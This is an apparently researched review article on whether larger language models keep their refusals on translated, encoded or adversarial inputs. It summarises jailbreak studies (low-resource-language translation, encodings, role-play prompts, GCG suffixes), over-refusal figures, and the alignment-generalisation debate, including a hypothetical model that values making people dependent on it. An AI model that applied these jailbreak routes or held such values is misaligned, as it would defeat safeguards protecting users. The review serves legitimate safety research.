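# Does scale make learned safety behaviour hold up on unfamiliar inputs?

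## Scale, learned safety behaviour and unfamiliar inputs

Before releasing large language models, companies train them to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly. Most of this safety training uses ordinary English text, but users write in hundreds of languages, upload photographs, paste in long documents and connect the models to other software. A released model therefore receives many inputs unlike those in its safety training.

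Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful requests, some of them about financial crime, with Google Translate and sent the results to OpenAI's GPT-4. The model complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English. In Zulu, it complied with 53% and refused 17%, and its replies to the remaining 30% were too confused to count as either. Zulu is a low-resource language, meaning that little text in it exists for training, while English has more than any other language.

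The pattern seen in GPT-4 also appears in Olmo-3.1-32B, a recent open model. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested the model on 200 harmful requests. It complied with none of them in English, but with an average of 13.7% of the translated versions across about 60 languages.

Developers have made models more capable largely by making them larger. If refusal also carries over to unfamiliar inputs more reliably as models grow, part of the problem shrinks without anyone working on it. Otherwise, developers have to work on each language and medium deliberately. The evidence is hard to interpret, mostly because "scale" and "safer" each cover several different things.

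### Where a model learns to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a vast collection of text. This teaches the model languages and general knowledge but does not reliably teach it to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to reproduce example answers, some of which are refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes this stage as pure imitation. Preference training then shows the model two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjusts its weights to make the better one more likely. For a harmful request, the better answer is a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that using human-written refusals as the preferred answers made Index, a small model, refuse too much and forget other skills, so its developers had the model write the refusals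 itself.

Honesty comes from the same training stages, though less directly. Pretraining supplies the facts, and the later stages can reward answers that admit ignorance or correct a user's mistake. Safety benchmarks often don't measure honesty. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that multilingual benchmarks scoring only refusal miss cases where a model goes along with a user's dangerous premise.

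Safety data makes up a small part of fine-tuning and preference training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the published recipe for the Olmo 3 models, with 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and then 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in the mix, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. There can be even less data in other languages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes an earlier Olmo model, reports an experiment that removed all multilingual data from fine-tuning. These later stages also don't fully determine a model's behaviour. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) ended pretraining on 500 million tokens of either web text or safety-related text, then gave both versions the same further training. The version that had seen the safety text kept more of its refusals.

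### What "scale" refers to

From here on, "scale" means only parameter count or pretraining compute. Parameter count is the number of adjustable weights in a model; Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion. Pretraining compute is the amount of arithmetic used in pretraining, roughly six operations per parameter per token in standard designs, so a developer can raise it by training a model of the same size on more text. People also use "scale" to mean a newer model generation, in which the data, the design and the safety training usually all change at once, or reasoning time, the amount of text a model generates before it answers.

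The difference is easy to see in Apertus, an open model family from Switzerland. On translated requests, Neuwinger and colleagues measured harmful compliance rates of 10.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 13.0% for the 70-billion-parameter model of the same generation, and 1.9% for a newer 8-billion-parameter model. All of the improvement came with the newer generation. Reasoning before answering can matter just as much. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen configurations of xAI's Grok models in English. The eight that did not reason before answering failed on 35.4% of harmful requests, and all sixteen together failed on 22.0%, which implies a rate of about 9% for the eight that reasoned. Readers of a chart that mixed the two kinds could easily mistake this gap for an effect of size.

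### Four kinds of input shift

An input shift is a difference between the inputs used in a model's safety training and those it receives later. The request may be in a different language or a different modality, such as an image or speech. A format shift keeps the language but changes the script, spelling, encoding or phrasing. In a context shift, the request may be ordinary but come at the end of a very long document, for example, or in the middle of a task in which the model uses other software.

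Real inputs combine these, and studies do not always separate them. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) separated language from format. On Korean translations of harmful requests, the 8-billion-parameter model Aya Expanse had a failure rate of 14%. The rate was 51% when repeated machine translation had made the Korean clumsier, and 98% when the Korean was in Latin letters. The last figure may be too high, because the scoring counted every coherent reply that was not a refusal as a failure, even if the model had misread the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) combined language with context. The ten models it tested could fetch a web page for a user, and did so for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in six other languages.

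It also matters whether an unfamiliar input arises in ordinary use, which is called a natural shift, or comes from an adversary, who can keep trying until something works. A 2024 study by Deng and colleagues, cited in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), found that low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to draw harmful content from a model, even without adversarial intent. The best-known figure from Yong and colleagues, a 79% success rate against GPT-4, is for an attacker who can pick whichever low-resource language works for each request. The most successful single language, Zulu, reached 53%.

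Repetition alone can have the same effect. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of a request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try. Over 392 tries, the number used in one published attack, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%. Another reason to keep natural and searched-for inputs apart is that a finding about one may tell us little about the other. In image recognition, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that accuracy under many natural shifts closely tracks ordinary accuracy, but accuracy under adversarial shifts does not.

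### Level and gap

The standard measure of failure is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. (The name has stuck even where nobody is attacking anything.) For $n$ requests with responses $r_1, \dots, r_n$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(r_i),$$

where $J$ is the judge, a person or another model, and $J(r_i)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Write $p_o$ for the ASR on ordinary inputs and $p_s$ for the ASR on the same requests after a shift. The shift gap is the difference in percentage points,

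$$\text{shift gap} = p_s - p_o,$$

and the log-odds shift is the same comparison after a change of scale:

$$\text{log-odds shift} = \ln\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} - \ln\frac{p_o}{1-p_o}.$$

The second formula is there because the significance of a percentage point depends on the starting rate. A rise of one point doubles the number of harmful answers when the rate starts at 1%, but increases it by only 2% when the rate starts at 50%. A hypothetical pair of models shows how much this difference matters.

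| | Ordinary ASR | Shifted ASR | Shift gap | Shifted ÷ ordinary | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 3 | 1.79 |
| Large model | 4% | 20% | 16 points | 5 | 1.79 |

The large model has the lower ASR in both conditions, and its ASR rises by less than half as many points under the shift. But the shift multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by exactly six in both models (from 1/4 to 3/2 in the small one and from 1/24 to 1/4 in the large one), an increase of $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ in log-odds. On this measure, the large model's refusals transfer no better, and its ASR rises by fewer points only because it started lower. By the ratio of ASRs, the large model transfers worse, since its ASR rose fivefold and the small model's rose threefold.

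The table supports the claim that larger models are safer, but not the claim that safety generalizes better in larger models. The first claim may be the one that matters to a user or a regulator, because the number of harmful answers depends on the ASR itself. The second matters for predicting what will happen with inputs that nobody has tested.

Researchers on image recognition ran into the same problem some years ago. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares accuracies on the log-odds scale because straight lines fitted best there. A model then earns credit for robustness only if it beats the accuracy under shift that its ordinary accuracy predicts, a quantity known as effective robustness. Zhang and colleagues carry a similar idea over to refusals. In their statistical model the log-odds that model $j$ responds safely to request $i$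 in language $L$ are

$$\alpha_i\left[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\right].$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's general robustness, $\beta_i$ the difficulty of the request, $\gamma_L$ the difficulty of the language, $\tau_{iL}$ any extra difficulty of that request in that language, and $\alpha_i$ how sharply the request separates safe models from unsafe ones. The quantity $\delta_{jL}$ is the model's own advantage or deficit in the language, and in English $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero. Subtract the English version from the version for another language and $\theta_j$ cancels. A larger model could have a much higher $\theta$ and transfer its safety no better at all; better transfer would have to show up in $\delta$. (The cancellation is exact for a single request and only approximate for an average over requests of unequal difficulty.)

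Log-odds also have a drawback, because they are undefined for Olmo's English ASR of 0%. An analyst has to add a small correction, and the result then depends on the size of that correction. With 200 requests, a single harmful answer changes the ASR from 0% to 0.5%.

A model that fails less often in English can still have a larger gap between English and translated requests. On a second set of requests, Neuwinger and colleagues found the larger Apertus model slightly safer than the smaller one in English (3.2% against 4.3%) but less safe after translation (14.2% against 10.5%). The gap can also be negative. Llama-3.3-70B had an ASR of 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation on their first set, and 22 of the 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested failed most often in English. A gap near zero may mean only that a model already fails on almost every English request, which leaves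 little room for its ASR to rise. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote adversarial requests for ten countries in their own languages, and Mistral-Large-3 had an ASR of 99.3% on the American ones and 98.8% on average.

Some researchers count only the requests that a model handled safely in English and measure how many of those fail in translation. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, did this for ten models and 78 low-resource languages and found average failure rates from 21.9% to 44.4%. But nine of the ten models changed rank across three ways of conditioning on safe English responses, even though the models' responses were the same each time. Rankings of models by how well their safety transfers deserve little weight unless they hold across different measures.

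### Three ways a comparison misleads

Comparisons of safety on unfamiliar inputs are biased against larger models, whose rate of harmful answers can rise simply because they understand more than small models do. In the web-page experiment of Nawal and colleagues, the share of harmful answers after the model fetched a page fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages for models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, but rose from 46.5% to 60.7% for four commercial models. The fall among the small models may partly reflect poor comprehension. When the researchers audited harmless replies that small models had given under instructions to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% were real refusals, and 51.5% were excuses about the language or failed answers.

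Choi and colleagues call the effect comprehension-masked safety, and they report the share of irrelevant or incoherent replies alongside the ASR. Of seven national models with an ASR below 35%, four produced more such replies than refusals. Partial failures of comprehension are harder to detect. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse adversarial requests, its answers were less harmful outside English (51 against 73 in English on a 100-point scale), perhaps partly because a length limit cut more of them short. Incomprehension does not explain every case. The Grok models also looked safer outside English, but Zhang and colleagues found incomprehension in only 2.2% of the models' responses.

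The judge can also err more on some models than on others. If it catches a share TPR of the truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, then a model whose true rate is $\alpha$ will on average show

$$\text{measured ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens because the judge's true and false positive rates are 76% and 16% on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second.

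It is less clear whether these errors vary with model size. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and found the smaller models' answers slightly harder to judge. The judges did little better than chance overall, but the sample was unusually hard because people had labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. Ratings also seem to depend on whether the judge and the model it rates are related. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe and a GPT-4o judge 18%, while the two agreed exactly on Claude 4.5 Opus. Judge errors that vary by language directly affect the measured safety gap between languages. Judges in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) typically matched human labels more than 85%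 of the time, but noticeably less often in Igbo.

Finally, a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero on every input, so its gap is also zero. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the stock example of a programmer asking how to kill a Python process. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an ASR of at most 0.5% in English and in translation, but it also refused 32% of the harmless requests in one set and 45% in the other. The newer Apertus model, which did so well in the results above, refused 25%, compared with 10% for its predecessor.

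A model that refuses many requests does not necessarily have a low ASR. Across the 21 models in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), over-refusal and ASR were almost uncorrelated, and one model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts while still complying with 11.7% of harmful ones. Comparing model sizes therefore requires matched harmless requests, which are surprisingly hard to write. Safety experts who checked the requests used by Neuwinger and colleagues agreed that a request was harmless only 65% of the time, so the over-refusal figures above are probably somewhat too high.

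## Why larger models might carry safety training further, or less far

Within a model family, larger models usually understand more languages, formats and indirect phrasings than smaller ones. This could make them safer on unfamiliar inputs, because they can recognise more harmful requests as harmful, or less safe, because they can also carry out more of those requests. Both effects could occur in the same model.

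### How scale could help

Safety training in English changes how a model responds to its internal representation of a request. If a harmful request in Swahili produces nearly the same representation as its English translation, the model should refuse both, even without any Swahili safety data. Larger models seem to share more between languages. Anthropic reports that its Claude 3.5 Haiku model shares more than twice the proportion of its features (internal patterns that represent concepts, such as largeness) between languages as a smaller model does. This finding is about general concepts, so it supports the argument's premise but doesn't show whether refusal also carries over between languages. If refusal does carry over, the log-odds shift between English and other languages should shrink as models in a family get larger, and it should shrink most in the languages that the small models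 represent poorly.

Larger models may also be better at recognizing harmful requests that are phrased indirectly or euphemistically. A model that works out the purpose of such a request can refuse it, while one that reacts mainly to alarming words would miss it. If this explanation is right, larger models should refuse more of these requests and still answer harmless ones phrased in the same style, whereas models that had only become more cautious would refuse both.

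Finally, larger models tend to learn more from each example, and some training experiments have found this for adversarial safety examples. Given the same safety data, a larger model should then have a lower ASR, but in ordinary English as much as on any other input. A model could learn a great deal from English refusals and apply it only to English, in which case its ASR in English would fall and its log-odds shift would grow.

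### How scale could hurt

The main argument on the other side comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which calls the problem mismatched generalization. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model picks up abilities that its safety training did not cover. When a request draws on one of those abilities, the model can follow it but has not learned to refuse it.

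Wei and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on 32 harmful requests. In plain English, the attack success rate was 3% for both models. When the requests were written in a common computer encoding, the rate rose to 34% for GPT-4, which could read the encoding. It stayed at 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they describe as the smaller model. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read the encoding, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 did better in other tests. For example, one role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. Size alone may not explain either difference, because GPT-4 also belonged to a newer generation with its own safety training.

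Some simple arithmetic helps to separate what a model understands from what it refuses. Let $u$ be the share of harmful requests in some unfamiliar form that a model understands well enough to answer, and let $r$ be the share of those that it refuses. Then

$$\text{ASR} = u\,(1-r).$$

Suppose a small model understands 10% of the requests and refuses half of those, while a large model understands 90% and refuses 80% of those. The large model refuses more of what it understands, but its ASR is 18%, compared with 5% for the small model. In the encoding test, only three of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were clearly refusals or harmful answers, and one of the three was harmful. All 32 of GPT-4's replies were clearly one or the other, and 11 were harmful. The harmful share of clear replies was about a third for both models, so the whole rise in ASR could have come from $u$. However, three replies are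 far too few to estimate $r$, and a model can also refuse a message it has not understood.

Because $u$ cannot exceed 1, better comprehension can raise ASR only so far. In any one language or format, ASR may rise with size while models are still learning to read it, but after that ASR can change only if $r$ does. Under mismatched generalization, $r$ should improve little unless developers extend safety training to the new form. Wei and colleagues also expect the number of readable forms to keep growing. GPT-4 gave unclear replies to 62% of the requests in a second encoding, and they thought its successor might be able to read that encoding. Users can also combine forms, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of forms.

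Wei and colleagues call a separate kind of failure competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a user can write a request that sets these goals against each other. The example they give is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training they take as the basis for GPT-4's. In outline, its training maximized

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\right) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\left[\ln \pi\right].$$

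$R$ is the reward for an answer, which is high when the model refuses a request it should refuse. The second term penalizes the model $\pi$ for moving away from $\pi_0$, the version that entered this stage of training, and the third rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much those two terms count. Safety is therefore only one part of the objective, and the other parts can outweigh it. Wei and colleagues conclude that scaling will not remove this conflict, because it comes from the objective, whatever the size of the model. They suggest bringing human values into pretraining instead. That suggestion fits the result in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, where safety-related text late in pretraining helped a model keep its refusals.

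Size could still affect which goal a model follows. Larger models follow instructions better, including harmful instructions and elaborate ones that a smaller model would lose track of. Some of the most complex prompts that worked on GPT-4 failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not follow them. Larger models should therefore do worse when a user's instructions conflict with safety training. They should do better when a developer's instructions support that training, for example by telling the model to refuse.

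Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter cannot block harmful encoded text that it cannot decode. Narrow safety training is not enough either. Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, refused every harmful role-play request (and a harmless one too). But at least one other kind of prompt got a harmful answer for each of the 32 requests. If Wei and colleagues are right, the shift gap should widen when a developer enlarges a model without changing its safety training.

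### The dispute over alignment and capabilities

A broader version of this disagreement is about whether the capabilities or the alignment of AI systems far more advanced than today's will extend further beyond their training. Alignment here means the match between what a system pursues and what people want. Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted that some system will eventually begin to work well in domains far outside its training, but that its alignment will not extend to those domains. He calls this the sharp left turn.

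Soares argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so almost any training pulls a system towards competence. He compares competence to a well that systems slide into. But competence doesn't determine what a system uses it for, he argues, and "there's no analogous alignment well to slide into." His main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans now understand this and use contraception anyway. Quintin Pope (2023) replied in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the sudden rise in human capabilities happened for reasons specific to evolution, so it is weak evidence about AI training.

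*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire AI, defends Soares's conclusion without relying on evolution. Suppose a model learns from flawed data that the answers to logarithm problems almost always begin with 2. Sooner or later some code fails or a simulated bridge goes wrong, which gives the model a reason to find and fix the error. But if the model learns to value making people dependent on it as well as being nice, no such failure exposes the flaw. The model can judge its values only by the values it already has, so the flaw may well remain.

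Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that alignment probably carries over to unfamiliar situations better than capabilities do, mainly because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. In preference training, the reward model that scores answers is often a small addition to a language model, sometimes a single layer, and works well without much effort. People also write about their values constantly, so a model learns them in pretraining. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also assume that it is bad.

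For refusals, an obvious drawback of that last argument is over-refusal in unfamiliar languages. Millidge also acknowledges that a capable model optimizing directly against a weaker reward model may find and exploit the reward model's errors, and he does not claim to understand fully how to instil values in an agent.

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between knowing what people value and acting on it. Millidge's evidence is mostly about knowing. Soares accepts that language models can answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, but considers this very weak evidence about alignment, because a system can understand a goal without adopting it. For refusals, researchers can test the two separately by asking a model whether a translated request is harmful and sending it the request in a separate conversation. If larger models get better at recognizing harmful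 requests in unfamiliar languages but not at refusing them, their knowledge is generalizing further than their disposition to refuse.

Results on unfamiliar languages and formats cannot settle the broader dispute. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, traces much of it to different assumptions about how autonomous the AI is. Optimists tend to imagine people supervising the system, and people have preferences even about things that nobody can do yet. For example, Byrnes firmly opposes making a super-plague, although he does not know how to make one. Pessimists imagine systems that develop ideas, select the good ones and build on them unsupervised, which keeps creating options that no training covered. A harmful request in Zulu is much closer to the optimists' scenario, since people already know the right response.

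Soares also expects systems to improve on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, so a good record on translated requests would not reassure him. He writes that he might change his mind if researchers gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI systems passed certain capability thresholds without such a turn, though he admits he could not specify those thresholds in advance.

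Researchers can test a narrower version of the dispute on existing models. Both refusal and ordinary knowledge have to transfer from the language of training to other languages. If Millidge is right, we would expect the transfer of refusal to improve at least as fast as the transfer of knowledge as models in a family get larger. If the transfer of knowledge improves faster, that would be evidence for Soares's side, and for mismatched generalization in particular.

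### How refusal transfers inside a model

A model's activations are the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Earlier work in English had found that a single direction in these activations largely controls whether a model refuses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for this direction in 14 languages. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in most detail, and included a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in one experiment. In each language they compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and the differences pointed in roughly the same direction in all 14.

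The shared direction also affects behaviour. Strengthening the English signal in Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Signals from German and Thai had similar effects, and weakening the English signal made the models comply more across the languages. A model of this size evidently does not need a separate refusal mechanism for each language.

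Wang and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to the activations themselves, which separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English. They measured the separation with the silhouette score. For a single request, let $a$ be its average distance from requests of the same kind and $b$ its average distance from requests of the other kind. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

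which is near 1 when the two kinds form distinct groups and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B the average score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. The harmful requests that the models answered tended to lie between the two groups.

It is unclear how much this explains. In Gemma-2-9B, the five languages rank in the same order by separation as by safety, with English best and Yoruba worst. But in Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba had the second-highest separation score and by far the highest rate of harmful compliance, 83%, while German had the lowest score and a rate of only 3.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba score is misleading because the harmful requests sit close together even though they are poorly separated from the harmless ones, but that does not explain the German result. They also cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found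 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A weak refusal signal could therefore mean that a model failed to detect the harm, or that it detected the harm and did not refuse, which is the same ambiguity as in the dispute between Soares and Millidge.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, traced refusal across layers in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They identified neurons that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary answers, then linked those in neighbouring layers that were active together or influenced each other to form what they call a safety pathway. Each of the nine other languages they studied shared only a small part of its pathway with English, but disrupting that part in Qwen3-8B raised the attack success rate on one set of translated requests from 33% to 92%. Disrupting a random selection of the same size left the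 rate at 32%. In Llama-3.1-8B, disrupting the shared part raised the rate from 31% to 53%. Languages that shared more of their pathway with English were also safer before any disruption.

Fine-tuning these pathways can also improve safety. When Miao and colleagues fine-tuned less than 1% of Gemma-2-9B's parameters, all on these pathways, the model's average attack success rate across five languages fell from 3.8% to 0.2%. They think failures outside English occur mainly because harmful requests do not activate the pathways, rather than because the model understands the language poorly. As an example, they describe a model that answers a general-knowledge question correctly and then complies with a harmful request in the same language. This is weak evidence, because recognizing harm may require a better grasp of a language than recalling a fact does.

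*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) reports findings that are harder to reconcile with a universal refusal direction. Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in eight languages, using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features. Safety-related features were strongest in the late layers of all three models, but in Llama and Gemma, languages shared these features most in the middle layers. To measure sharing between two languages, they took the five most informative features for each and divided the number in common by the number of distinct features in both lists combined. In Qwen's late layers, Arabic and Russian scored 0.52 for features associated with harmful answers, while English scored no higher than 0.13 with any other language.

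The findings may conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Wang and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, whereas Upadhyaya and Sikdar looked for features that predict whether the model's response is harmful. Five features are also a small sample. But English was also isolated on a second measure, which compared the features' directions, so these factors may not explain all of the conflict.

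Safety features also differ in how closely they are tied to the language of the text. Upadhyaya and Sikdar swapped features associated with harmful answers in Vietnamese for their Chinese counterparts. In Llama this barely affected the language of the replies, but in Qwen it cut the share of Vietnamese lines by 61 percentage points. So even models of about the same size can differ in how refusal transfers.

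The models named here all have 7 to 9 billion parameters, except one with 14 billion. The three studies show how refusal can pass between languages in such models, but not that it passes more easily in larger ones, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar warn that their findings may not hold at other sizes. A direct test would repeat these measurements within a single model family, for example from about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. If scale helps because of shared representations, the overlap with English and the separation of harmful from harmless requests should both increase with size.

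### Knowledge transfer as a comparison

There is more direct evidence about size for ordinary knowledge. Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCLKTBench*, taught models new facts in one language and tested them in others. The facts concerned films, music and sports events that appeared at least six months after the end of a model's training data, such as the final score of a baseball game. The researchers discarded any item that a model already seemed to know. They then trained each model on documents in English, Japanese, Mandarin, French or Spanish, and asked multiple-choice questions in all five languages. If $A$ is the number of questions that a model answers correctly in both the training language and another language, and $B$ the number that it answers correctly only in the training language, then

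$$\text{transfer success} = \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

Six models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had average scores ranging from 57% (OLMo-2-7B) to 75% (Qwen2.5-7B). Each question had four options, so a model that learned the facts in one language and guessed in the others would score about 25% there. Transfer was weaker for Japanese and Mandarin than for the three European languages.

Guo and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within each family. Larger models transferred more knowledge in every family, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Size made a clear difference for films and sports but little for music, where scores were already high, so a ceiling effect may explain some of the levelling off. The 18-point range among models of similar size suggests that training data and methods matter a good deal.

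Migone measures the equivalent for safety, which is how often a model fails on translated requests that it handled safely in English. If refusal transfers the way knowledge does, this failure rate should fall with model size about as quickly as the success rate of knowledge transfer rises. A fair comparison would use log-odds. It would also need more languages, because all five in LiveCLKTBench are high-resource and some of the worst refusal failures occur in languages such as Zulu and Yoruba. If refusal depends on the same shared representations as knowledge, its transfer may improve with scale but still level off well below 100%.

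## Training experiments that vary model size

If the larger models in a released family refuse more reliably, the cause may be their size or a difference in how the developer trained them. Researchers can separate these explanations by training models of several sizes on the same data and testing them on unfamiliar inputs. Few have done so because training large models is expensive, and much of the evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones.

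Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive of these experiments in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They worked mostly with classifiers that choose between two labels, so errors are easy to identify without a judge. Their Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and all came from models pretrained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens of text. They also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

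Two of the six classification tasks were ordinary language problems, spotting spam (Spam) and telling positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDB). Two were mechanical, checking whether two passwords match (PasswordMatch) and finding the longer of two words (WordLength). In the other two, Helpful and Harmless, the model had to pick which of two conversations showed a more helpful or more harmless assistant. A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tested whether the released Qwen2.5 Instruct models refused harmful requests.

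The attacks added a short string of tokens to each input. One attack chose the tokens at random, while two stronger ones, GCG and BEAST, searched for tokens that would cause an error. Howe and colleagues defined the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of inputs that a model handled correctly before the attack but got wrong after it.

### Robustness before adversarial training

Without safety training, the effect of size depended on the task. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. On Spam, larger classifiers were more vulnerable over part of the range, with a higher attack success rate at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful.

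Robustness also varies irregularly with size in reward models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which had apparently received no adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and an attack that injects sentences succeeded more often on larger models.

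The refusal task gave a cleaner result, with robustness rising steadily from the smallest Qwen2.5 Instruct model to the largest. Before the attack, the smallest model refused only about 56% of the harmful requests, compared with 98% for the largest. The ASR covers only requests that a model first refused, so the smallest model was tested on those it refused most readily, which if anything should have made it look more robust. Howe and colleagues attribute the trend to the models' safety training, which is plausible, but they had no versions of the models without that training for comparison.

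The benefit of scale also depends on the attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, tested three Qwen2.5 Instruct models on 200 harmful requests, allowing up to ten attempts at each. The attack success rate of GCG was 99% at 0.5 billion parameters, 81% at 3 billion and 73% at 7 billion. With ready-made jailbreak templates, the rate fell only from 99% to 98% to 94% across the same sizes. When another language model rewrote the requests, it was still 97% at 7 billion.

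Failure rates on templates are close to 100%, so the drop in percentage points understates the improvement. In log-odds, the fall from 99% to 94% is about 1.8, half the fall of 3.6 for GCG, although both figures are imprecise because the rates are so close to 100%. Even so, a model that fails on 94% of requests is hardly safer in practice than one that fails on 99%.

### What adversarial training costs at each size

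In adversarial training, a model learns from inputs that have already fooled it. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They did this for Pythia models of every size and for Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary inputs held steady or improved.

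Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given ASR, which makes them more sample-efficient. They were less compute-efficient, because each round on a larger model takes more arithmetic. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put numbers on both effects by reanalysing the published data. For Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters on the Spam task, the training needed to bring the ASR under 10% varied with parameter count $N$ roughly as

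$$\text{examples} \propto N^{-0.42}, \qquad \text{compute} \propto N^{0.60}.$$

The exponents for examples ($-0.42$) and total compute ($0.58$) are consistent, since compute per example grows roughly in proportion to model size $N$ and $1 - 0.42 = 0.58$. A model ten times larger would need about 38% as many examples but about four times as much compute. Pretraining compute for the Pythia models also grows in proportion to $N$, so the compute used for adversarial training fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest. Whether greater size makes adversarial training easier therefore depends on whether a developer is short of attacked examples or of compute.

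The exponent for compute may be too low. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest five so that every size used similar compute, and they strengthened the attacks more gradually in the longer runs. Canale notes that this probably inflated the compute figures for small models. The four smallest models did have identical schedules, but the estimate from them alone is 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the exponent is too low.

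Larger models may show better sample efficiency because they start closer to a fixed target, even if they learn no more from each example. Howe and colleagues found that models of different sizes improved at similar rates, and that large models that began with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

### When the attack changes after training

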